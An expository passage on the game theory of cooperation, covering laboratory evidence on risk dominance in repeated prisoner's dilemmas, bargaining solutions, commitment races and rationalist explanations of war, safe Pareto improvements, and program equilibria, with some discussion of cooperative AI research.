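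The same calculation works with the rescaled payoffs g and ℓ. Two grim-trigger players earn 1/(1 − δ) each and two constant defectors earn 0. When the two types meet, the defector earns 1 + g and the grim-trigger player −ℓ. The strategies are equally good when p/(1 − δ) − (1 − p)ℓ = p(1 + g), which gives

p* = (1 − δ)ℓ / (1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g − ℓ)).

This is Embrey and colleagues' formula for games with a known last round, except that the expected number of rounds, 1/(1 − δ), replaces the fixed number. Researchers call p* the size of the basin of attraction of always defecting, because always defecting is the better choice for every belief between 0 and p*. If δ is too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium, no belief makes the grim trigger worthwhile, so researchers set p* to 1.

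Cooperation is risk dominant in this reduced game if the grim trigger does better against an opponent who is equally likely to use either strategy, so p* must be no more than 1/2. Putting p = 1/2 into the equation gives 1/(1 − δ) = 1 + g + ℓ, and the condition becomes

δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ).

| R | Lowest δ for equilibrium | Lowest δ for risk dominance | p* at δ = 1/2 | p* at δ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
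| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.16 |

The loss from cooperating with a defector, ℓ, does not appear in the equilibrium condition, but it has the same weight as g in the risk dominance condition. If the payoff for cooperating with a defector fell from 12 to 0 in the game with R = 40, the equilibrium threshold would stay at 0.40, but the risk dominance threshold would rise from 0.61 to 0.70.

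Considering only the grim trigger and constant defection is a drastic simplification, but it is less arbitrary than it looks. The grim trigger loses to a constant defector only in the first round, and Blonski and Spagnolo showed that if any cooperative strategy risk-dominates always defecting, the grim trigger does too. Tit-for-tat gives the same thresholds because it earns as much as the grim trigger does, both against a copy of itself and against a constant defector. In *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Spagnolo, Blonski and Ockenfels derived the stricter threshold differently, from axioms that a rule for choosing between equilibria should satisfy.

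### Six games and 266 students

Dal Bó and Fréchette chose the six treatments of their 2011 experiment to fall on different sides of the two thresholds. They ran 18 sessions, three per treatment, with 266 students. Within a session the payoffs and the continuation probability stayed the same, and the computer drew new pairs after every repeated game. Sessions lasted about 50 minutes, and each student played between 23 and 77 repeated games. The table gives the percentage of students who cooperated in the opening round, both for the first game and for all games together. The last column is an estimate of how many students were always defecting after 110 rounds of play.

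| δ | R | p* | First game | All games | Always defecting, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | 1 | 34 | 10 | 92 |
| 1/2 | 40 | 0.72 | 54 | 19 | 78 |
| 1/2 | 48 | 0.38 | 57 | 39 | 53 |
| 3/4 | 32 | 0.81 | 34 | 26 | 65 |
| 3/4 | 40 | 0.27 | 37 | 61 | 11 |
| 3/4 | 48 | 0.16 | 57 | 85 | 0 |

Beginners barely responded to the incentives. With R = 40, more of them cooperated in the first game when δ was 1/2 than when it was 3/4. The treatments drifted apart as the students gained experience, and the direction depended on the thresholds:

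| Cooperation is… | Opening-round cooperation, games starting in rounds 1–10 | Games starting in rounds 111–120 |
|---|---|---|
| not an equilibrium | 28.6% | 5.5% |
| an equilibrium but not risk dominant | 31.4% | 22.5% |
| an equilibrium and risk dominant | 46.5% | 70.6% |

The middle row conflicts with Tirole's assumption, because these students could have sustained full cooperation but moved away from it with practice. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that for experienced players to cooperate, it is necessary but not sufficient that cooperation be an equilibrium.

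Risk dominance is not sufficient either. In three of the nine sessions where cooperation was risk dominant, fewer students cooperated in the last game than in the first. The only treatment in which all three sessions reached high levels of cooperation was δ = 3/4 and R = 48, where a 16 percent chance of meeting a cooperator is enough to justify the risk. In coordination games that people play once, by contrast, they usually settle on an equilibrium that is both risk dominant and better for everyone.

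Basin size ranks the treatments by cooperation better than distance from the equilibrium threshold does. The game with δ = 1/2 and R = 48 clears that threshold by 0.42, while the game with δ = 3/4 and R = 40 clears it by only 0.35. Yet students cooperated much less in the first game (39 percent against 61 percent), which is consistent with its larger p*.

Students' choices also depended heavily on whom they happened to meet. In the treatment with δ = 3/4 and R = 40, students whose previous partner had opened by cooperating were 34 percentage points more likely to open by cooperating with the next. To estimate the long-run effect of such reactions, Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted a learning model to each student and simulated a thousand sessions per treatment. Cooperation became almost universal in the most favourable treatment. With δ = 1/2 and R = 48, it stayed around 40 percent however long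 the simulated students played. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, it fell to roughly the level of single-play games, and no simulated session reached full cooperation.

### The same pattern in 32 treatments

Dal Bó and Fréchette's later survey goes beyond these six treatments from one laboratory, pooling 157,170 choices by 2,415 subjects across 32 combinations of δ, g and ℓ. In their first repeated game, 54 percent of subjects cooperated in the first round where cooperation was risk dominant, and 36 percent where it was not. By the seventh game the figures were 56 and 16 percent, and by the fifteenth, which fewer than half of the subjects reached, they were 63 and 20 percent. Nearly three quarters of the subjects came from papers that Dal Bó or Fréchette had co-written, but the main results also hold in other researchers' data.

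Four treatments in the survey show the effect of ℓ almost in isolation. All had g = 1 and δ = 3/4, so δ was well above the equilibrium threshold of 0.5. In the first round of the seventh game, 59 percent of subjects cooperated when ℓ was 0.25, 54 percent when it was 0.5, 40 percent when it was 1, and none when it was 8. The treatments came from different laboratories and the last one had only 20 subjects, but a player who considered only the equilibrium condition would have no reason to treat the four treatments differently.

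Incentives begin to matter once cooperation is risk dominant (p* below 1/2), and cooperation then rises gradually as p* falls. When p* is above 1/2, experienced subjects cooperate about as rarely as in a single play, and how far above makes little difference. Below 1/2, each reduction of p* by 0.1 is associated with about 11 percentage points more cooperation by the fifteenth game. Cooperation was risk dominant in two treatments with δ = 0.875, but 86 percent of subjects cooperated in the seventh game when p* was 0.05 and only 30 percent when it was 0.35.

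Researchers don't yet know whether p* is the best measure of the risk. The amount by which δ exceeds the risk dominance threshold also predicts cooperation, and in the treatments chosen so far, the two measures are too closely correlated to tell which is better.

### Talking before the game

If doubt about the other player stops people from cooperating, reducing that doubt should help even when the payoffs stay the same. Andres (2024) tested this in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* with 132 students at the University of Potsdam. They played five repeated games with T = 100, R = 90, P = 80 and δ = 3/4, each against a new partner. In half the treatments, partners could chat freely for 60 seconds before the first round. The payoff S for cooperating with a defector was either 70 or 0, which makes ℓ either 1 or 8. The equilibrium threshold for δ is 0.5 in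 both cases.

| | p* | Cooperated in round 1, all games | Mean belief that partner would cooperate, last game |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 70, no chat | 0.33 | 51% | 41% |
| S = 70, chat | 0.33 | 97% | 82% |
| S = 0, no chat | 0.80 | 22% | 16% |
| S = 0, chat | 0.80 | 78% | 69% |

Nothing bound the students to what they typed, but chatting greatly increased both cooperation and confidence. The students still had some doubt about their partners. In the last game with chat, everyone cooperated when S was 70, but only 70 percent did when it was 0. Students who were certain their partners would cooperate would have had no reason to care about S. The chats also suggest doubt, since a text-sorting algorithm divided them into two groups, and the words "risk" and "trust" came up repeatedly in one of them.

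Andres therefore proposes a threshold for players who are fairly but not entirely confident. For any belief p, the grim trigger is the better choice if

δ ≥ (pg + (1 − p)ℓ) / (p(1 + g) + (1 − p)ℓ).

With p = 1 this is the equilibrium condition, and with p = 1/2 it is risk dominance. Andres suggests p = 0.9 for players who can talk, which gives thresholds of 0.53 for S = 70 and 0.65 for S = 0. That value is high, since students who could chat put the probability at 69 to 85 percent on average. At 69 percent, the threshold for S = 0 would be 0.82, above the actual δ of 0.75. The formula explains well why S still matters after a conversation, but predicting cooperation with it requires knowing how much confidence the conversation will create.

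Other work supports the idea that beliefs drive these choices. Gill and Rosokha asked players which strategies they expected others to use. The answers strongly predicted who cooperated, and most players chose strategies that would do well if their expectations were right.

### More players, more doubt

With more than two players, each player is unsure about more people. In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2025) predicted how much this should matter and tested the prediction on students at the University of Pittsburgh. In their game, a player who cooperates gets $20 if everyone else in the group also cooperates. If all defect, each gets $11. Whatever the others do, defecting pays a player X dollars more than cooperating, where X is 9 or 1, but a single defector is enough to lower everyone else's payoff. After each round, the game continues with probability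 3/4.

A player who tries the grim trigger gives up X dollars in the first round. If all the others use it too, the player gains $9 in each later round, and there are three later rounds on average. Trying it is worthwhile if the probability that all the others cooperate is at least X/27, which is 1/3 when X is 9 and 1/27 when X is 1. This threshold does not depend on group size, and full cooperation is an equilibrium in groups of any size. But if each of the N − 1 others cooperates independently with probability p, they all cooperate with probability p^(N−1). When X is 9, p must be at least 0.33 in a pair and at least 0.69, the cube root of 1/3, in a group of four.

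Boczoń and colleagues picked two more games in which a lower cost of cooperating offset the larger group, keeping the values of p* the same. The table shows results from the last five of 20 repeated games.

| Players | Cost of cooperating | p* | Cooperated in round 1 | Cooperated in later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 0.33 | 50.3% | 45.0% |
| 4 | $1 | 0.33 | 79.2% | 40.9% |
| 4 | $9 | 0.69 | 3.5% | 0.6% |
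| 10 | $1 | 0.69 | 35.7% | 18.4% |

Increasing the group from two players to four at the same cost almost eliminated cooperation. Group size would have made no difference if players had expected the others to all cooperate or all defect together, so they evidently treated each additional person as a separate risk.

The calculation predicts cooperation better in later rounds than in the first. Pairs at $9 and groups of four at $1 have the same p* and cooperated at similar rates in later rounds, although many more people in the groups of four cooperated in the first round. People seem willing to try cooperating when it costs only a dollar, and to give up when it fails. In the last five games of the two treatments with p* = 0.69, no player saw all the others cooperate.

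In one variation, Boczoń and colleagues kept the groups of four and the $9 cost but required only two cooperators for everyone to get the benefit. These groups succeeded in 25.5 percent of rounds, against 36.0 percent for pairs, even though the pairs also needed two cooperators and had only two people to supply them. Players in the groups had to guess both whether enough others would cooperate and whether they could leave the job to someone else, which added a conflict over who should bear the cost. A player gains from cooperating only if exactly one of the other three does so, and no value of p makes that likely enough to justify the cost.

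A history of low cooperation did not keep players from cooperating more once the incentives improved. Some sessions changed the group size without warning after ten games, still at $9. When groups of four became pairs, first-round cooperation jumped from 18 to 60 percent at once and stayed there. When pairs became groups of four, it held at 60 percent in the next game and then fell to 17 percent over the following nine. A habit of cooperating therefore does not seem to last when the incentives worsen. Duffy and Fehr (2017), in *Equilibrium selection in similar repeated games*, likewise found that groups who had learned to play a repeated stag hunt efficiently did not carry this over to a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

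Boczoń and colleagues also let groups of four chat before each game, at the $9 cost that had nearly eliminated cooperation. Cooperation was 98.8 percent in the first round and 80.6 percent in later rounds. They then repeated this with δ = 1/2. At that value full cooperation is only just an equilibrium, because a player who cooperates breaks even only if completely certain that all three others will too. Cooperation fell to 30.0 percent in the first round and 4.4 percent in later rounds. Conversation can move people from a bad equilibrium to a good one, but not if the good equilibrium doesn't exist or has no margin for error.

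The basin also predicts the behaviour of some simple computer programs. Boczoń and colleagues simulated 1.8 million games between Q-learning programs, which keep a running estimate of each action's payoff and increasingly choose the action with the higher estimate. Programs that learned only from the payoffs they received cooperated about as often as people at most values of p*, but almost never cooperated when p* was above 1/2. Programs that also learned from the payoff the other action would have given cooperated only when p* was very small.

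### Predicting cooperation before anyone plays

Thresholds separate games where cooperation is more likely from those where it is less likely, but they do not predict how often players cooperate. In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder (2024) tried to predict the cooperation rate in a session without data on how its participants played. They enlarged the survey's collection to 161 sessions with 2,612 participants, leaving out games that people played only once. Over all rounds, participants cooperated 10.5 percent of the time where cooperation was not an equilibrium, 18.6 percent where it was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, and 53.6 percent where it was both.

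Their model has six parameters. It assumes that people learn only how to open a game. After the first round, everyone follows the same rule: a player almost always cooperates after mutual cooperation, almost never after mutual defection, and about 35 percent of the time if one cooperated and the other defected. The probability of opening with cooperation is

1 / (1 + exp(0.268 − 1.291Δ − e)),

where Δ is δ minus the risk dominance threshold and e is the player's experience, which starts at zero. After each repeated game, the player's total payoff times 0.182 is added to e if the player opened by cooperating, and subtracted if the player opened by defecting.

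In a game with g = ℓ = 2 and δ = 0.8, Δ is exactly 0 and a beginner cooperates with 43 percent probability. After five rounds of mutual cooperation, which earn the beginner 5 points, the probability rises to 66 percent. If the beginner instead defects on a cooperator and both defect from then on, the beginner earns 3 points and the probability falls to 31 percent. A cooperator who meets a defector loses 2 points and also becomes less likely to cooperate again.

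The learning model's mean squared error in forecasting average cooperation was 73 percent lower than that of a forecast of the same rate for every session. A simple regression on Δ reduced the error by 63 percent, and the best machine-learning method reduced it by 72 percent. The learning model's advantage was clearer when Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder tested the models on kinds of games they had not seen. There it reduced the error by 80 percent, while the best machine-learning method reduced it by 73 percent. In the learning model, players' experience accounts for about 88 percent of the differences between treatments at the end of a session, and their first reaction to the payoffs accounts for the rest. Risk dominance seems to predict cooperation so well mainly because it indicates whether people who try cooperating will find it profitable. Evolutionary models rest on a related idea,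 with reproduction or imitation in place of personal experience.

In the data, first-round cooperation rises during a session when Δ is above 0.15 and falls when it is below 0. In between, it stays at about 50 percent on average, but individual sessions vary a great deal. Two of the three risk-dominant treatments in the 2011 experiment lie in this middle range, with Δ at 0.11 and 0.14, which helps explain why risk dominance gave mixed results there. The variation persisted with far more practice when Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder simulated sessions of 10,000 repeated games at intermediate values of Δ. Cooperation at the end ranged from zero to 79 percent across the middle 90 percent of sessions, although every simulated player had started with the same inclinations and learned by the same rule.

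## What if players want different deals or hide what they want?

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can easily tell which outcome counts as cooperation. Many real disputes offer several ways to cooperate, and players want different ones even when they would all accept any of them over no deal. They may also hide what a deal is worth to them, or be unable to commit to keeping it.

### Two fair ways to share a computer

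Suppose Alice and Bob share a computer that can run for twelve hours a day, and neither can use it until they agree on a schedule. Alice can use all twelve hours and values each equally. Bob has a single six-hour job and no use for more time. Each gets a payoff of 1 for getting everything they want and 0 for getting nothing. The efficient agreements lie on the line v₂ = 2 − 2v₁, where v₁ is Alice's payoff and v₂ is Bob's. The line runs from (0.5, 1), where each gets six hours, to (1, 0), where Alice gets all twelve. Without an agreement they stay at (0, 0), the disagreement point.

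A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one agreement from every such problem. In 1950, Nash proposed maximising the product of the players' gains over the disagreement point. Here the product is v₁(2 − 2v₁), which is largest at v₁ = 0.5, so Alice and Bob get six hours each. In 1975, Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed that all players should get the same fraction of the most they could hope for. Alice and Bob could each hope for at most 1, so v₁ = v₂ = 2/3, which gives Alice eight hours and Bob four.

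Each rule has a good principle behind it. If Bob could use all twelve hours as productively as Alice, both rules would give them six hours each. When Bob needs only six hours, Nash's rule keeps this split because it would not have chosen the schedules that are now pointless anyway. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule moves two hours to Alice. But suppose new software lets Bob finish 70 percent of his job in the background while Alice uses the computer all day. Nash's rule now picks that outcome, so Bob's payoff falls from 1 to 0.7 even though the software only gave him more options. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, his payoff rises from 0.67 to 0.81.

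If Alice insists on her eight hours and Bob on his six, they both get nothing, because their claims total fourteen hours and only twelve are available. This can happen even when they know each other's payoffs perfectly.

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when different developers train AI agents on different ideas of fairness. In one of their repeated games, two agents each choose B or S. They get 4 and 1 if both choose B, 2 and 2 if both choose S, and nothing if they differ. A rule that maximizes the total favors B, one that does the most for the worse-off agent favors S, and one that maximizes the product of the agents' expected payoffs favors tossing a coin between the two. Impartiality can rule out some equilibria, but it does not always leave only one. For example, if the two equilibria gave (15,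 10) and (1, 11), no impartial rule would pick the second.

The agents used learning algorithms designed to produce cooperation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that had trained separately cooperated when they met. In the games with several fair outcomes, separately trained agents with the same idea of fairness did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and those with different ideas of fairness did much worse. In a more complex game, some agents mistook the other agent's idea of fairness for defection and punished it.

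Stastny and colleagues then let each agent accept several ideas of fairness. If an agent noticed that the other was following a different idea, it picked again at random from its own list, and it punished only real defection. Coordination failed only when the two lists had nothing in common. But flexible agents are easy to exploit. If Bob accepts either rule and Alice accepts only Kalai–Smorodinsky, Bob ends up with four hours, so each of them wants to be the inflexible one.

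### Racing to commit

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other can then only swerve or crash. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences will want to commit before they learn what others have committed to. They may therefore commit before thinking carefully, and two of them may do so without knowing of each other's commitments. In Kokotajlo's example, a larger version of the quarrel between Alice and Bob, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies. One counts demanding more than Nash's solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as the limit. Their commitments lock them into war when they meet. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems could make such commitments more easily than people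 can, by altering their own code, but is not certain that the problem is large.

Delays in checking commitments have the same effect. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of some resource. If verification takes time, both may lock in the demand before either learns what the other has done.

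One suggested defence is to make greedy demands unprofitable without always refusing them. If Bob considers six hours fair, he could accept a demand for eight with 74 percent probability. Alice would then expect 5.9 hours from demanding eight, less than she gets by asking for six. A commenter on the agenda argued that smart agents would solve the whole problem with such policies. The agenda's author replied that the policy deters only someone who expects it, and that Alice may have committed to demanding eight hours because she expected Bob to use a different one.

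Another post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), proposed that an agent could resist pressure by not simulating the other agent until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. He or she now defends the proposal only as a way to prevent disaster when the agents' demands overlap slightly.

### Hiding what a deal is worth

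Alice and Bob at least know each other's payoffs. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered a seller with one object and a potential buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to them but not to the other. The two values are independent, each may fall anywhere in some range, and the ranges overlap. Both traders want to maximise their expected profit, either can refuse to take part, and no outsider adds money. The paper proves that under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can guarantee that they trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

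The theorem covers every procedure because any equilibrium of any bargaining game has an equivalent in which both traders honestly report their values to a broker, who applies a fixed rule. The proof therefore only has to show that no such rule works. Suppose both values are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the rule makes the traders trade whenever the buyer values the object more. A buyer with value v gets the object with probability v, the chance that the seller's value is lower. A buyer with the slightly higher value v + ε could pretend to have value v and get the same deal for an object worth ε more to them. To keep this buyer honest, the rule must give them at least εv more profit than a buyer with value v. Adding up these increments gives a buyer with value v a profit of at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. The same reasoning gives the seller at least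 1/6 on average. But trade creates only 1/6 in total, because the buyer values the object more in half of all cases, and then by 1/3 on average. An outsider would have to supply the missing 1/6.

Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure for these traders is to name prices at the same time and trade at the average if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In equilibrium, a seller with value s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value b offers 2b/3 + 1/12. If the object is worth 0.5 to the seller and 0.7 to the buyer, the seller asks for 0.58, the buyer offers 0.55, and they miss a gain of 0.2. They trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The probability of a trade is 9/32 and the average gain from a trade is 1/2, so the expected gain is 9/64 out of a possible 1/6. The traders miss 44 percent of the worthwhile trades but only 16 percent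 of the value, because the trades they miss are the least valuable ones.

The result can fail when its assumptions change. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, each with equal probability, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) allowed the object's value to a trader to depend on the trader's wealth. They found that efficient trade is possible if the traders' preferences do not respond too strongly to their private information.

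### Why rational states fight

Disputes that can end in war raise the same problem with more at stake. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight, since both would be better off reaching the same result without fighting. Suppose states A and B dispute $100, a war costs each $20, and each wins with probability 1/2. The expected value of fighting is then $30 for each state, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if A wins with probability p and the states' costs are c_A and c_B, measured as shares of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − c_A and p + c_B.

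Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational states might miss these bargains. One is that states have private information and a motive to misrepresent it. Suppose A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand and knows only that B's cost of war is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $40. A could safely demand $50. If A demands d dollars more, B fights with probability d/40, so A's expected payoff in dollars is 50 + d/2 − d²/40. This is highest at d = 10, so A demands $60 and accepts a one-in-four risk of a war that an even split would have avoided.

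A learns nothing if B simply says how costly war would be, because whatever the truth, B wants to make the statement that leads to the smallest demand. Fearon proved that free announcements change neither the demand nor the risk of war in any equilibrium where A does not randomise. Talk was far more effective in the laboratory games of Andres and of Boczoń and colleagues, where both sides wanted the same outcome and stood to gain from being believed.

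In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted such warnings, since their secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Actions such as mobilising troops are more convincing than warnings, often because they create a real risk of war. Giving proof can also be dangerous. In 1904, Japanese leaders knew that their army was stronger than Russia believed, but explaining how they planned to win would have reduced their chance of winning.

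### Promises that stop being worth keeping

Fearon's other reason is that a state may be unable to commit to a deal, even when nobody is hiding anything. Suppose A and B now dispute $100 every year and value each year 0.9 times as much as the one before (δ = 0.9), so the whole stream is worth $1,000. A war costs each side $200, and the winner takes everything from then on. A has a 30 percent chance of winning a war this year, but a 70 percent chance from next year on.

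If B attacks now, it expects 0.7 × 1,000 − 200 = $500, and A expects $100. A permanent split of $55 a year for B and $45 for A would be worth $550 and $450, so both would prefer it. But from next year on, war is worth only $100 to B, and A can keep the peace by giving B just $10 a year. Even if A gave B the full $100 this year, B's total would be only 100 + 0.9 × 100 = $190. B therefore attacks while it is still strong. In general, it does so when

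δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning before and after the shift, and c_B is B's cost of war as a share of one year's prize. B isn't afraid that A will attack later. It is afraid of the peace it will have to accept. A could prevent the war by giving away some of the sources of its new strength, if they can be transferred.

A large advantage from striking first has a similar effect. In the single $100 dispute with costs of $20, suppose whoever attacks first has a 75 percent chance of winning. Each side then expects $55 from a surprise attack and needs at least that much to stay peaceful, but together they would need $110, and only $100 is available. Repetition may not help, because a player who loses everything can't punish the attacker later.

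Fearon considered a third explanation, that some prizes can't be divided, but found it less convincing because states can compensate each other or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Two states could draw lots for a throne, but the loser might then fight anyway. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's account to AI rivalry and argues that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

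### Revealing secrets on condition

Verifiable disclosure would prevent some of these failures, but it can make the player who discloses vulnerable. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of a country that could avoid war by letting foreign inspectors confirm that its army is strong. But the inspectors would also learn where the country is open to a sneak attack, so it keeps them out, and war can follow.

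DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore let players make disclosure conditional. Each player submits a commitment that can depend on the others' commitments. It reveals the player's secret and carries out an agreed plan if everyone else has made the matching commitment. Otherwise, it reveals nothing to whoever deviated and punishes them. The country can now admit inspectors on condition that the other side has committed to accept a certain split and leave the weak point alone. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such commitments can sustain any feasible payoffs, including efficient ones, that give all players at least as much as they could expect under punishment, whatever their private information. The seller and buyer with values of 0.5 and 0.7 could reveal those values and trade at 0.6. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that traders can lie about their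 values.

The result assumes that disclosures cannot be false, that commitments are binding and that players can respond to each other's commitments. The last two assumptions also remove the problem of shifting power, which arose only because A could not bind itself. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither today's institutions nor today's AI systems have these abilities to the required degree. Computer programs might acquire them, but a program that reveals its code may also reveal its secrets. One remedy they suggest is to put copies of the agents in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's code but report only what the commitments allow. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical, and that different agents' commitments may be incompatible. Conditional disclosure also does not determine which plan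 the players should agree on, so Alice and Bob would still disagree even though they have no secrets to reveal.

### Making disagreement less costly

Players who can't agree on a split may still agree to make a clash less damaging. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced this idea in 2022 as the safe Pareto improvement, a change to how players bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, however they would have bargained otherwise. It generalises Oesterheld's earlier proposal of surrogate goals, which Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* dates to unpublished work in 2016. For example, an agent might become as willing to give in to a threat against some of its money as to a threat against people it protects. Someone who wants a concession can then threaten the money instead, and if the threat fails and they carry it out, they destroy only money.

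*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) analyzes a version of Chicken in which player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 0. Swerving is always better for player 2, who would therefore never normally concede. Before playing, the two players sign a binding agreement that each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper and then do what the agreement specifies.

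| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If player 1 writes "dare" and player 2 writes "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 gives back 3 of the 8. If both write "dare", a lottery makes them crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise. The agreement has to keep some risk of a crash, because players would otherwise dare more often. It turns every payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5, which leaves the players' incentives unchanged. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each dares one time in six with or without the agreement. Two players who both expect to win the original game can therefore accept the agreement.

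This argument assumes that players never choose options that are always worse for them, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. They must also be able to make binding joint commitments and, in this example, pay each other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that if players can also bet with an outsider on how the game will end, safe Pareto improvements exist in nearly every game in which the players' total payoff can vary. Their earlier paper, *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), studies commitments that others can verify only afterwards, and proves that it can be computationally hard to decide whether a safe Pareto improvement exists.

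In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé have the players submit programs that bargain as before but look for a better outcome if their demands clash. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player will want to use such a program and end up no worse off than by giving in completely. If Alice still demands eight hours and Bob six, Alice gets at least the six hours that Bob's demand leaves her, and Bob gets at least the four that Alice's leaves him. They then risk wasting only two hours a day instead of twelve.

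The guarantee is relative to what the players' original strategies would have produced. Players who can make binding commitments might have made different ones, and Oesterheld and Conitzer's framework doesn't ensure that a safe Pareto improvement is better than the result of those other commitments. Oesterheld calls this a gap in the justification, and DiGiovanni and his co-authors try to close it by allowing for any program the players might have chosen.

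Protection against clashes may also encourage larger demands. Bob no longer loses anything by insisting on six hours, since he gets at least four even if Alice won't give way. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* predicts that players will anticipate this and take part only if doing so doesn't encourage the other player to ask for more. Alice would then want evidence that Bob would have demanded six hours anyway. The agenda treats the kind of evidence she would need as an open question.

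## Can players who read each other's programs cooperate in a single play?

Conditional disclosure and safe Pareto improvements both require players who can bind themselves and show others that they have done so. Such players can also cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. The philosopher David Gauthier gave an early version of this argument in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), but for people, who can read each other only imperfectly.

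### Cooperating with those who seem cooperative

Gauthier compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always makes the move that earns the most points, and therefore defects. A constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone who seems to be another constrained maximiser and defects against everyone else. In the running example with R = 40, if everyone can see everyone else's disposition, constrained maximisers earn 40 points from each other and 25 from straightforward maximisers, while straightforward maximisers always earn 25.

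If people judge each other imperfectly, constrained maximisers sometimes fail to recognise each other and sometimes cooperate with an impostor. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, p the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the probability that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximiser for another constrained one. With payoffs rescaled so that mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0, a constrained maximiser expects rp − (1 − r)qℓ and a straightforward maximiser expects rq(1 + g). The constrained disposition pays better when

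p/q > 1 + g + ℓ(1 − r)/r.

In the running example, the right side is 2.5 if half the population are constrained maximisers and 9.5 if a tenth are. If they recognise each other 80 percent of the time, they come out ahead when fooled up to 31 percent of the time in the first population, but only up to 8 percent in the second. So a disposition may never spread, even if it would do well once it was common.

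Another problem is that a player whom others have judged to be a constrained maximiser can still gain 10 points by defecting. Gauthier held that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it, but many philosophers disagree. The dispute doesn't arise for computer programs, because the code that others read also determines the move.

### Submitting a program instead of a move

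In a program game, each player submits a computer program that reads the other programs' source code and chooses a move in an ordinary game, such as the prisoner's dilemma. The players get the payoffs from those moves. A program equilibrium is a set of programs such that no player gains by changing only their own program. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) suggests that program games could model AI agents, institutions with open rules, or even prompts that a language model carries out.

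The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it CliqueBot. If both players submit CliqueBot, each earns 40. If one player submits anything else instead, the other's CliqueBot defects and the player who switched earns at most 25, so both submitting CliqueBot is an equilibrium. Defecting would still earn more against a fixed move, but changing programs also changes the opponent's move.

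In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz used this idea to prove a folk theorem. Players can get a combination of payoffs in a program equilibrium exactly when they could produce it by choosing their moves independently, possibly at random, and it gives each of them at least their minmax payoff. To get these payoffs, each player submits a program that checks whether the other programs are the agreed ones. If they are, it chooses its move as agreed. If one is not, it helps hold the player who submitted that program to their minmax payoff.

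In a single play, two programs can sustain even the unequal bargain of 26 and 45 points on average, without either player needing to be patient. In the repeated game, only a very patient victim would accept that bargain.

They don't remove the bad equilibrium either. If one player submits a program that always defects, the other can't earn more than 25 with any program. More generally, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that any equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomises is still an equilibrium when players submit programs. So players still have to coordinate on a cooperative equilibrium.

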